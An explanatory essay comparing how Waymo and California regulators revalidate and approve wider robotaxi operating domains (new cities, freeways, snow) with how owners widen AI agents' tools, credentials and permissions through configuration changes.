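# Widening the operating envelope of robotaxis by revalidation and of AI agents by configuration

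## What an operating envelope is and two ways of widening it

An operating envelope is the set of places and conditions in which a system may act, the tools and data it may use, and the tasks it may perform. A robotaxi company that wants to widen its envelope to include a new city or type of road normally gathers new evidence first, and in some places it also needs a regulator's approval. The owner of an AI agent can often widen the agent's envelope by changing a setting.

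A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, steers, brakes and watches the road for the whole trip. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reports more than 450,000 paid trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Waymo calls these trips "rider only", meaning that no driver or safety specialist sits in the vehicle.

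An AI agent is a program that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. It is usually built around a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. The model acts through tools, which are software that can fetch a web page, edit a file, run a command or query a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agents as "compound software systems" that contain one or more AI models. Because the model is only one part of the agent, someone can change what the agent can do without changing the model.

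### The driving domain

For cars, most of the envelope has an established technical name, the operational design domain (ODD), which means the driving conditions an automated driving system is designed for. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for testing and deploying autonomous cars, long defined the term in section 227.02(j) of title 13 of the state's regulations. The version in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines the ODD as the domains where the designers intended an automated system to "properly operate". The definition's open-ended list includes geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and daylight.

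The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, and the old citation for the ODD now leads to the definition of an "avoidance area". California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7, Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* moves the ODD to section 227.02(mm) and defines it as the set of operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". Its examples are environmental limits, time of day and certain traffic or roadway characteristics. The older definition is still the better checklist because it also mentions area and speed, which the rules continue to restrict. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8, Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs approval before it deploys cars in a new area or raises their maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

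Waymo's filing shows how broad an approved domain can be. In California, the domain covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit, at all hours, and in rain and fog. The only weather exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. The main limit is the map, which was the only part of the domain description that changed when the DMV approved an expansion in November 2025. The new territory includes San Diego and Sacramento.

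The domain's limits are meant to be built into the vehicle as well as documented. The California DMV requires a company to certify that it designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain it has identified.

The service area is the part of the approved domain where the operator currently offers rides. Waymo says it may adjust its "operating parameters", including geographic areas, for some or all of its cars at various times, for instance by restricting them at certain hours or around certain road features. So robotaxi operators also have settings, and they have a good deal of freedom to change them without a new DMV application as long as the cars stay within the permit. The contrast with AI agents is therefore one of degree.

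### Dimensions of a car and of an agent

The vocabulary for agents is less settled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the factors outside the model into deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it runs in. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them.

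*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead separates agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, which grows with the agent's set of tools, and autonomy is the extent to which the designers meant the agent to run without its user. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

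Together, these sources suggest the following dimensions. Each row pairs a robotaxi dimension with an agent dimension only for convenience, so a car's speed, for example, does not correspond to an agent's credentials.

| Car | A step outward | Agent | A step outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A second city | Tools | A web browser in addition to a code editor |
| Road type | Freeways in addition to city streets | Data | Customer records in addition to source code |
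| Speed | 65 mph roads after 35 mph roads | Credentials | An administrator's key in place of a read-only one |
| Weather | Dense fog | Task scope | Releasing software as well as writing it |
| Time | Nights as well as days | Length of unattended work | A run overnight in place of ten minutes |
| Fleet size | 1,000 cars in place of 100 | Human approval | Review afterwards in place of consent beforehand |

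The dimensions of a car's operating envelope are mostly physical, and an outsider can check them. A regulator can draw the area on a map and read the speed limit off a sign. An agent's dimensions are harder to assess one at a time because the effect of each depends on the others. A database tool that can only look up records with a read-only credential may be able to delete them with a different one. Some tools are also very general. Stix and colleagues advise anyone granting an affordance to consider every action it could enable, which is feasible for a calculator but close to hopeless for a command line, which can reach whatever the account behind it can reach.

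### Four things that can change

Fleet size and human approval sit awkwardly in that table. An extra car takes no car anywhere new, and dropping an approval step gives the agent no new tool. People call both of these expansion, reasonably enough, but it helps to keep four kinds of change apart:

1. the system itself, meaning the vehicle, the driving software or the AI model;
2. its envelope, meaning where, in what conditions and with what tools and data it may act;
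3. its oversight, meaning who watches, who can step in and which actions wait for a person;
4. the amount of use, in cars and miles or in users, sessions and tool calls.

California DMV lists seven changes that a company may not deploy without prior approval. Five concern the envelope: road type, maximum speed, area, days or hours of operation, and the removal of restricted conditions. The other two are a new make or model of vehicle and a different level on the industry's scale of driving automation, which can also alter whether somebody in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. A larger fleet is not on the list. However, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department's announcement of the rules, includes fleet size with location, speed and weather among the limits the department can impose when something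 has gone wrong.

Several of the four often change at once. The approval Waymo received in November 2025 added territory and let the company deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai, in both old and new territory. If crash figures shifted afterwards, an analyst would have to work out which change was responsible. An office that installs a newer model, connects it to the company's email and switches off confirmations on the same afternoon would face the same problem, probably with less data.

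The amount of use affects evidence through exposure, which is the amount of operation in which a harm could have occurred. Expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure. If a fleet averages one injury crash per million miles and grows from 2 million to 10 million miles a month, the expected number of injury crashes rises from two to ten a month, even though no car has become less safe.

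A wider envelope works on the rate. If a share *f* of the miles is on freeways, the overall rate is

*r* = (1 − *f*) × *r*(city) + *f* × *r*(freeway).

As long as *f* was zero, the company's record measured only *r*(city). Another hundred million miles on city streets would give a very precise estimate of *r*(city), but they would be evidence about *r*(freeway) only to the extent that the two kinds of driving are alike.

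The point applies even more strongly to agents. An agent that has run ten thousand sessions with read-only access could not have deleted a customer's data in any of them, so its record includes no exposure to that harm.

### The claim inside every expansion

Anyone who widens an operating envelope assumes, explicitly or not, that the earlier evidence still holds under the new conditions or that new evidence covers them. Revalidation means gathering that new evidence before the system acts under the new conditions. Many expansions rely on both assumptions. Waymo writes that experience has shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments", which is an assumption of the first kind. It adds that it completes "a thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area, judging readiness against its own criteria.

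With an agent, the typical expansion is a configuration change, which alters the agent's settings, instructions, credentials or connected tools but not the model itself. One such setting is the permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. Whoever makes such a change is making a claim of the first sort, though the change may not seem to need evidence because the model is the same one that passed whatever tests its developer ran. The claim is often fair, since letting an agent read a second folder of a project it already works on probably changes little, and researchers have tested some agent settings in controlled studies. But a good test score for the model is not enough to support the claim. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It notes that current evaluations rely mainly on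 capability benchmarks and argues for measuring the two separately.

Even good evidence leaves residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, so expanding the envelope means accepting some of it. California requires that a deployed driving system not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", so the judgment stays with the department. For agents, Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives a system only the permissions its task requires. This rule keeps the envelope small but does not settle how much risk is acceptable when a task requires more permissions.

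### Freeways and a production database

When a robotaxi operator with a long record on city streets adds freeways, its cars drive faster, encounter few pedestrians or traffic lights, and have to merge into fast traffic. An automated car that cannot continue its trip falls back to what regulators call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping on or beside a freeway is different from stopping at the kerb of a quiet street, so evidence that this fallback protects people in town is not enough to show that it protects them on freeways.

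Whether this operator needs permission depends on its current permit. If the permit covers only city streets, California requires an amended application. If it is as broad as Waymo's, freeways are already in the approved domain, and the company can decide under its DMV permit when to start using them.

A coding agent might write changes to a company's software and test them on a copy of the company's data. Someone then gives it write access to the production database, which holds the real customers' records. This may require only a different credential, with the same model, tool and instructions. In the terms of Stix and colleagues, the affordance has hardly changed, since the agent already had a database connection, but the permission and the deployment context have both changed. A mistaken command that would previously have spoiled a test copy can now delete real orders. If the same person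 also lets the agent run commands without confirmation, the agent has less oversight in a wider envelope.

The company decides whether its robotaxis can use freeways, possibly together with two state agencies, since the DMV permits the driving and the Public Utilities Commission separately regulates carrying passengers. Whoever holds the administrator's password decides whether the AI agent can access the database, and that person may well be the engineer most frustrated by the agent's lack of access.

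A second question is what evidence supports the decision, and a third is what baseline to judge it against. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, but the comparison it cites in its filing uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so a freeway service would need a different benchmark. The coding agent could be compared with a human engineer who has the same access, with its own record before the change, or with leaving the job undone, and the result could easily depend on which baseline is used.

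Finally, the decision to widen the envelope may turn out to be wrong. The California DMV can then cut an operator's fleet, domain or hours, or require a person on board, and it can do so at once if it finds an imminent hazard. For an AI agent, an administrator can revoke a credential in seconds. Neither step reverses harm already done, such as an injury to a passenger, and the deleted orders can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup.

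## How a robotaxi company decides it is ready for a new city or road type

Before Waymo's cars carry anyone without a driver in a new place, the company holds a readiness review to judge the driving system against stated criteria and decide whether to deploy it in a given context. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria and explains who makes the decision. All nine authors work for Waymo, so this is the company's own account. Industry standards and regulators currently define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk."

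The review covers one configuration at a time, meaning specific hardware and software in a given vehicle for a given use, such as ride-hailing. Approval applies only in a specific context, which Favarò and colleagues define by the vehicle and operational set-up, the ODD for that release, the locations and the size of the deployment.

If any of these changes, the company has to reassess whether it is ready, because the evidence depends on all of them. A different vehicle may brake differently and have its sensors in different places. A wider ODD adds requirements that engineers have to verify. In a new city, the human drivers Waymo compares its cars with may crash more often or less often. A larger fleet increases exposure, so the same rate of blocked junctions per car could go from hardly noticeable with 50 cars to a daily nuisance with 1,000.

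In a blog post about its paper *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo says it applies the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, moves into "brand new areas" and new vehicle platforms. Fleet growth isn't on that list, but each approval also sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, so growth beyond that maximum should need another decision. Neither publication explains how large a change must be to require a full review. Denver was plainly a new area, but it is harder to say whether Torrance and El Segundo were when Waymo added them to its Los Angeles service (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

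### The twelve criteria

Three of the criteria concern engineering. For system safety, analysts list what could cause the vehicle, the software or the service around them to fail or fall short, then estimate how likely each cause is and how bad its worst plausible result would be. Any cause whose risk exceeds the target needs a remedy. For cybersecurity, they similarly weigh how hard an attack would be against the damage it could do. For verification and validation, engineers write requirements, attach measurable tests to each and analyse the risk of every requirement that has not yet passed its tests.

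Another six concern driving. Collision avoidance testing assesses the system in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out in front of it. In each scenario, evaluators compare the system with a reference driver on whether a collision occurs and how likely an injury is. One reference driver that Waymo uses internally is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. This is a demanding standard because real drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. The evaluators grade scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score, so the system can do worse than the reference driver in some scenarios and still pass. The test leaves out problems that the robotaxi causes itself, for instance by entering a closed lane.

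To assess predicted collision risk, analysts estimate crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare the estimates with a benchmark for human drivers. They use real collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier service, along with counterfactual simulations, which replay an event with something changed, such as a safety specialist not braking. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the gap between the car and the human benchmark, whether the new release performs worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

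Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to match the conditions its cars drive in, which matters a great deal in a new city. In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in a dense city centre and 2 in a quiet suburb. A robotaxi with a predicted rate of 2.5 in both places would have a rate about 38% lower than human drivers in the centre and 25% higher in the suburb. A company that used the city-centre benchmark in the suburb would wrongly conclude that its cars were safer than human drivers there, even if it had predicted its own crash rate correctly.

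A car could keep its crash rate low by stopping whenever it was unsure. To prevent this, the impeded progress criterion sets target rates for improper stops, slowdowns and strandings, in which staff have to retrieve the vehicle. The targets depend partly on the scale of the deployment. Reviewers look at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips the car could not finish and the likely contribution to collisions. But an average rate can hide many cars stopping at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to robotaxis blocking streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

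The high-severity assessment starts from a list of foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury. Reviewers check how much of the list the testing covers and how well the system performs, both when it causes a conflict and when it responds to one. They also track how often testers discover new such scenarios, since frequent discoveries would suggest the list is far from complete. The other driving criteria cover traffic rules and encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.

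The last three criteria cover known problems and ones that may be found later. Staff rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause in its context. Any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. After launch, a field safety team monitors the fleet and can suspend part or all of the service.

Waymo's reviewers combine the twelve results by judgment rather than adding them into one score, because a fully quantitative total of such different risks "is not currently achievable", as Favarò and colleagues write. No criterion formally outranks another, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments or restricted existing ones. Relying on judgment seems reasonable when the evidence ranges from crash rates to the completeness of a hazard analysis, but it means two careful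 reviewers could disagree about the same twelve reports.

### Who approves a release, and on what terms

Each criterion has an owner, a technical expert at the company who oversees the method, proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and remains accountable for the whole process. It also approves the targets, which the company sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins. Fixing the targets first makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

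The board decides how to deploy a release as well as whether to deploy it. It can leave a difficult condition, such as denser fog, out of the ODD. It can also phase the software in across the fleet and in each city, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues give rain as a reason for dividing miles by city. The same range of rainfall may be in scope everywhere, but one city may get much more rain than another, so rain may affect residual risk differently in each.

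Waymo also maintains a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Much of it is about the review process. It explains why using the company's methods consistently should lead to acceptably safe releases, and it tests that reasoning for weaknesses. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods led the team that wrote the safety case. Another internal reviewer, who is also independent of the work being assessed, checks for bias, but none of these people are independent of the company.

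### Denver, from first drives to public rides

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) outlines how the company enters a new city. Waymo compares the system's driving there with "a proven baseline", presumably its performance in cities it already serves, and looks for local characteristics. Engineers refine the software where needed, test the changes on the road and in simulation, and include them in regular releases. Once the company approves rider-only operation, its employees usually ride before the public does.

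This process took a year in Denver. Waymo (2025) announced on 2 September that it would arrive that autumn with two kinds of vehicle, each with a different generation of its driving system. Its staff mapped the streets in manually driven vehicles, according to The Colorado Sun. Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025) describes supervised autonomous driving as the usual next stage.

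In July 2026, ten months after Waymo's cars arrived in Denver, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless trips were weeks away. Waymo said the same day that only employees would ride at first. *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (Blyn, 2026) reported that the public could book from 1 September, so the employees-only stage lasted less than eight weeks.

Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* that employees in Dallas would begin riding without safety drivers within weeks. Waymo also opened the service there to the public in two steps, first to people on its interest list in February 2026 and then to everyone else in August, after nearly 150,000 riders had used it.

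Each stage limits a different risk. During supervised testing, a specialist can take over when the car makes a mistake. The employees-only stage has no specialist, but the company runs few trips and can easily question the passengers. This stage does little to protect pedestrians and other drivers, who share the road with a driverless car from the first employee trip.

The search for local differences also finds only what the test cars encounter. Westword reported that after Waymo's cars arrived in Denver, the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, so they had little chance to practise on snow there. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, and that other vehicles were driving through snowstorms in Minneapolis. That driving can help with snow in general, but it gives the cars no practice on Denver's own streets after a storm.

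### Freeways

Waymo took much longer to get ready for freeways than for any one city. Lee (2025) reports in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that the project that became Waymo could already drive on freeways under supervision by 2013. Lee explains that removing the human supervisor is the difficult part.

CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025) relays a remark by Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann that critical events happen less often on freeways. Each mile of testing there thus provides less of the evidence the company most needs. Waymo added tests on closed courses and in simulation, where engineers can create the rare events on purpose. Those tests depend on someone having thought of the event, and the simulated ones also depend on the simulation being realistic enough.

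In January 2024, Waymo announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for employees only. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) explains that the company based this step on millions of freeway miles driven with a specialist present. Some of those miles came from heavy trucks. Under the review's definition of context, a truck is a different vehicle and a trip with a specialist on board is a different operation, so the miles were useful but indirect evidence about a driverless car.

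The public got access 22 months later. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, at first only for some riders. It cites as evidence millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests, along with testing and operational preparation. It gives no crash rate for freeways and does not identify the tests the system had to pass. Favarò and colleagues mention freeways as a case in which separate reviews check whether the company can support the new service and manage incidents. Such a review might cover, for example, how staff would reach a car that had stopped beside fast traffic.

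When Waymo opened Dallas to all riders in August 2026, it still planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as "the final step" before carrying the public on them, despite approval for freeways in three other regions. So the company treats Dallas freeways as partly new, even though its cars had driven on freeways elsewhere for years.

The main problem that emerged was road works. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them in July, and in November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after some entered an active construction zone. The company said that the latest construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have raised its crash rate. Collision avoidance testing would not have caught them either, because the robotaxi itself caused the problem. The criteria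 on traffic rules, high-severity scenarios and field safety should have caught this weakness, but their targets are not public.

### Snow

A company can open service in a city before it has approved driving in all of the city's weather. In July 2025 Waymo said it had "not yet validated" driverless operation in snow, according to the Denver Gazette (2025). That October, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described four steps towards validating it.

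Waymo's first step was to learn the range of winter conditions, from light dustings to whiteouts and from slush to ice. It had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The second step was to build a system for varied conditions, with heated and self-cleaning sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road. When the car detects poor grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking. The third step was validation, which combined road driving with closed-course tests of events such as losing traction on ice, and with simulations of rare cases like a heavy snowfall in New Orleans. The fourth was to expand the service under guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions.

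This is a plan for gathering evidence, and Waymo published no results with it. Waymo's "tens of thousands" of miles in snow amount to less than one mile for every thousand of the over 100 million driverless miles reported in the same post. The following month, in a notice about Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) said it was still validating its newest system.

Denver then became the company's first city with substantial snowfall. It gets about 56 inches a year, while Nashville, previously the company's coldest city, gets under five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. In late November 2026 the company was still testing in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The September launch is best read as approval for Denver's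 streets but not yet for its winter. Approving the two separately is sensible, provided the service reliably stops when snow arrives.

### Does performance transfer between cities?

Waymo calls its system "generalizable" and says that the local details requiring refinement "are becoming fewer with every city". After a visit to San Diego, Waymo (2025) reported that the system was "easily adapting" there. If these claims are right, the company can reuse most of its evidence from one city in the next and needs to test only what is different.

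Some evidence supports the claim. Waymo uses one driving system across its cities, and much of the task is the same in all of them. It offered public service in five metropolitan areas in November 2025 and in 14 cities by the following September, according to its announcement of the Denver, San Diego and Tampa openings. In its analysis of 270 million driverless miles, the company also reports far fewer injury crashes than in its human benchmarks.

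However, that analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, the same five areas that Waymo already served in November 2025, so it contains no results from the cities that the company entered more recently, relying on the transfer claim. In every city, the cars also began public service only after local testing and refinement. A good record afterwards is evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show that the system would have driven well on arrival. A stronger test would be to publish how the system performed in each new city before anyone refined it, and what the engineers then changed. Waymo's comparison with its baseline should already contain most of this information, but *Safe, Routine, Ready* gives no figures from it.

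Flooding is one local feature that can keep results in one city from carrying over to another. Rain is within the cars' approved conditions in California, but a storm's effect on a street depends on the street's drainage and slope. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May 2026 because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, and that similar trouble halted its Bay Area service that November. Months of safe driving in ordinary rain would have revealed little about how the cars handle flooded streets.

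Police and road crews also have local habits. In one of the November freeway incidents, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles during a "traffic break", in which they deliberately slow the traffic behind them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo's planned services in London and Singapore will involve a larger change because people there drive on the left.

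A shared system can also have the same weakness in every city. If the software misjudges standing water in San Antonio, it may well do so in Atlanta. Waymo acted on this kind of reasoning when it suspended freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets after California's order, which applied only within the state. To be consistent, a company that counts good results as evidence about every city must count bad results the same way, as Waymo did in this case.

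### What outsiders can check

Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria but no numerical thresholds. They say that collision avoidance has a minimum score for each group of scenarios, but not what the scores are. In the high-severity criterion, they give the frequency that makes a scenario a priority only as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators need to agree on how to measure risk before they can agree on minimum benchmarks, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of its targets. Their argument is reasonable, since a passing score means little to someone who does not know the test. But Waymo already uses internal targets, and it could publish them alongside its methods without waiting for the rest of the industry.

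The company also judges its own evidence. Its employees propose the targets, run the tests, write the reports and approve the release, and its executives have a commercial interest in opening new cities. Setting targets in advance and separating the safety case from the methods guard against self-deception, but they do not let an outsider confirm that a particular release met its targets in Denver. Published crash data provide a partial check, but only after launch has exposed the public to the risk. A state permit can add an outside decision before launch.

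The paper also says that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without the company's wider safety processes, most of which it leaves out, and that the criteria are likely to change. It warns other companies against adopting the list without those processes.

Even so, Waymo has disclosed a good deal about how it makes these decisions, and it says no autonomous vehicle company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge earlier disclosures by two autonomous trucking companies. Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, and Gatik has published a framework for assessing a safety case.

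Among Waymo's direct competitors, Tesla still had a safety operator in every commercial robotaxi in November 2025, according to Lee. Lee had seen no reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was offering freeway rides to the public, although it already offered driverless rides in cities. The Los Angeles Times reports that both companies, like Waymo, claim their technology is safer than human drivers. Such claims concern overall performance, so a city's residents could not learn from them what either company requires of its cars before sending them there.

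## What regulators approve when a robotaxi's domain grows

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies before it could sell driverless rides in San Diego and Sacramento, and the approvals came almost nine months apart. The DMV approved the larger driving domain on 21 November 2025. Waymo filed an updated Passenger Safety Plan with the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January 2026, and the commission's staff approved it on 14 August.

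### What each agency examined

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the letter approving the expansion, explains that the DMV checks an application for the required information and certifications and also applies its "unreasonable risk" test.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, now sets out in more detail what evidence a company must provide to widen its domain. The company must describe an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation, and drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The department can ask for more information and consult outside experts. Waymo got its approval five months before these rules existed, so this expansion did not have to meet them.

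A company of Waymo's size can easily meet a 25,000-mile requirement. A hundred test cars each driving 100 miles a day would do it in two and a half days. Spread evenly over the 18 counties in Waymo's expansion, 25,000 miles is about 1,400 per county. That might reveal common local problems, but it is far too little to measure the rate of rare crashes, so a decision under the new rules has to rest mainly on the safety case.

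The CPUC's review concerns passengers rather than driving. The Passenger Safety Plan has to explain how riders find the right car and get out safely, how they can reach the company during a trip, and what staff do about a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle. These measures also have to work for riders with disabilities. Waymo's update described a way for riders to find their car by honking its horn, an urgent-help prompt on the in-car screen, and a tool for sending a replacement car after an interrupted trip, none of which is evidence of how the car drives in Sacramento.

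On 1 May, the staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later, describing its age requirements for accounts, its in-vehicle detection of minors and its incident response teams. The staff found the reply responsive and the plan complete, but in their letter they did not report any test of whether the detection works.

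### Which changes need a filing

A company with a CPUC deployment permit must file an updated plan when it intends to change its operations in a way that would "materially affect the approaches" in its current plan. The company is the first to judge whether a change is material. The "approaches" are its methods of protecting passengers, so a change that makes the driving harder may not require an update.

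According to Waymo's filing, freeways, for example, were already in its approved domain by March 2025, eight months before the company opened them to the public. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, a public list of these filings, includes none from Waymo between March 2025 and January 2026. Waymo therefore began carrying the public on freeways without a separate filing, although it had spent years preparing to do so.

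The DMV's list of seven changes that need prior approval leaves less to interpretation. For speed increases, the DMV measures the 15-mile-per-hour margin from the speed on the approved permit, so a company cannot avoid review by adding 10 miles per hour twice. But fewer changes need approval as a permit gets broader. Waymo's permit is already so broad that new road types, higher speeds and longer hours no longer trigger a review. The company would still need approval for new territory, another vehicle model, a different level of automation, or driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice.

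### The approved territory and the service area

Before November 2025, Waymo's approved area covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The area now includes parts of 18 counties. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) lists twelve in the north, from Sonoma to Santa Cruz, and six in the south, from Ventura to San Diego.

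Road to Autonomy's newsletter *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* puts the approved territory at roughly 40,000 square miles. Electrek reports that Waymo's service area across all 11 of its cities was about 1,400 square miles in May 2026. Even if all of that had been in California, it would have covered only 3.5% of the approved territory. The newsletter's estimate is rough and may include a lot of desert in San Bernardino County, but halving it would raise the share to only 7%.

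Within that territory, Waymo can decide which neighbourhoods to open, in what order and at what hours. Most expansions that residents notice are therefore company decisions.

The DMV's approval of driverless deployment in Sacramento can't have been a finding that Waymo's cars were ready for that city, since Waymo itself had not yet reached that conclusion. Almost nine months later, on the day of the CPUC's decision, a Waymo spokesperson said the company was preparing to launch in San Diego later that summer and "continuing to validate its technology in Sacramento", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*.

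This arrangement can still be reasonable, because a department that reviewed every neighbourhood would need a large technical staff and would mostly repeat the company's work. But approving a whole territory at once makes sense only if the company's readiness review works as well in Sacramento as in San Francisco, and if the company will hold off on launching when the results are poor.

### The suspension and the complaint about delay

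The CPUC suspended Waymo's request during the review, which was a routine step. When the same thing happened to Waymo's 2024 request, Insurance Journal explained that a filing staff have not approved within 30 days is suspended for up to 120 more, and that the agency can then extend the suspension. Waymo's dates fit this procedure, since 150 days from 28 January is 27 June, the first deadline on the commission's list. Electrek reports a later deadline of 25 September. A suspension does not affect the service a company already runs.

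The review was nevertheless much slower than the two before it.

| Expansion | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC staff approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José, more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Parts of 18 counties, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

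Electrek calls this "nearly seven months of regulatory grinding for one filing". The complaint is partly fair, because the staff took three months to ask questions that Waymo answered in two weeks, and another three months to decide. But Waymo waited 68 days after the DMV's approval before it filed, compared with eight and nine days for the earlier expansions. The delay probably mattered little in Sacramento, where Waymo was still validating the cars, but may have mattered more in San Diego, which opened to the public the month after the approval.

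Companies also objected to the DMV's new rules before the department adopted them. Covington reports that commenters thought the safety case requirement went further than UL 4600, an industry standard for safety cases, and worried about outside experts seeing confidential material. The DMV rejected the first objection and said contracts would address the confidentiality concern.

Covington advises companies to allow for regulatory lead time when planning a change. Under the California DMV's rules, the department has 30 business days to tell a company whether its application is complete and another 30 to point out deficiencies. It cannot approve driverless vehicles until 30 days after a public notice. Some provisions took effect at once and others are being phased in. The rules may not last in their current form, because the California Teamsters have vowed to challenge them in court and some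 state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### What cities can and cannot object to

Anyone may protest a filing like Waymo's within 20 days. Two San Diego bodies did, while 29 letters supported the company. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, feared that stopped robotaxis would block streets or trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their communities. Its taxicab advisory committee made similar arguments about drivers' jobs and uneven regulation, and asked the CPUC to reject the filing.

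CPUC staff ruled that neither protest had valid grounds. Valid grounds include material errors in a filing or a violation of the commission's orders, but not objections to a policy the commission has already settled. The staff only had to decide whether Waymo's plan met the existing requirements. They referred the arguments about taxis and local control to a separate rulemaking, and wrote that the DMV was responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads.

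This left the transit agency with no good place to raise its concern about blocked tracks. The DMV had approved the domain two months before Waymo filed with the CPUC, and the CPUC would not consider the matter as a protest. The staff partly addressed the concern in May when they asked about disruptions, but their questions were about riders' safety, not delayed trolleys. In the rulemaking, a judge also asked companies about the San Francisco power cut, and Waymo answered.

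Other local governments had met the same obstacle in 2024, when the City of South San Francisco, San Mateo County and Los Angeles's transportation department were among those who protested Waymo's expansion. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, which the full commission adopted that June, upheld the staff's finding that their grounds were invalid.

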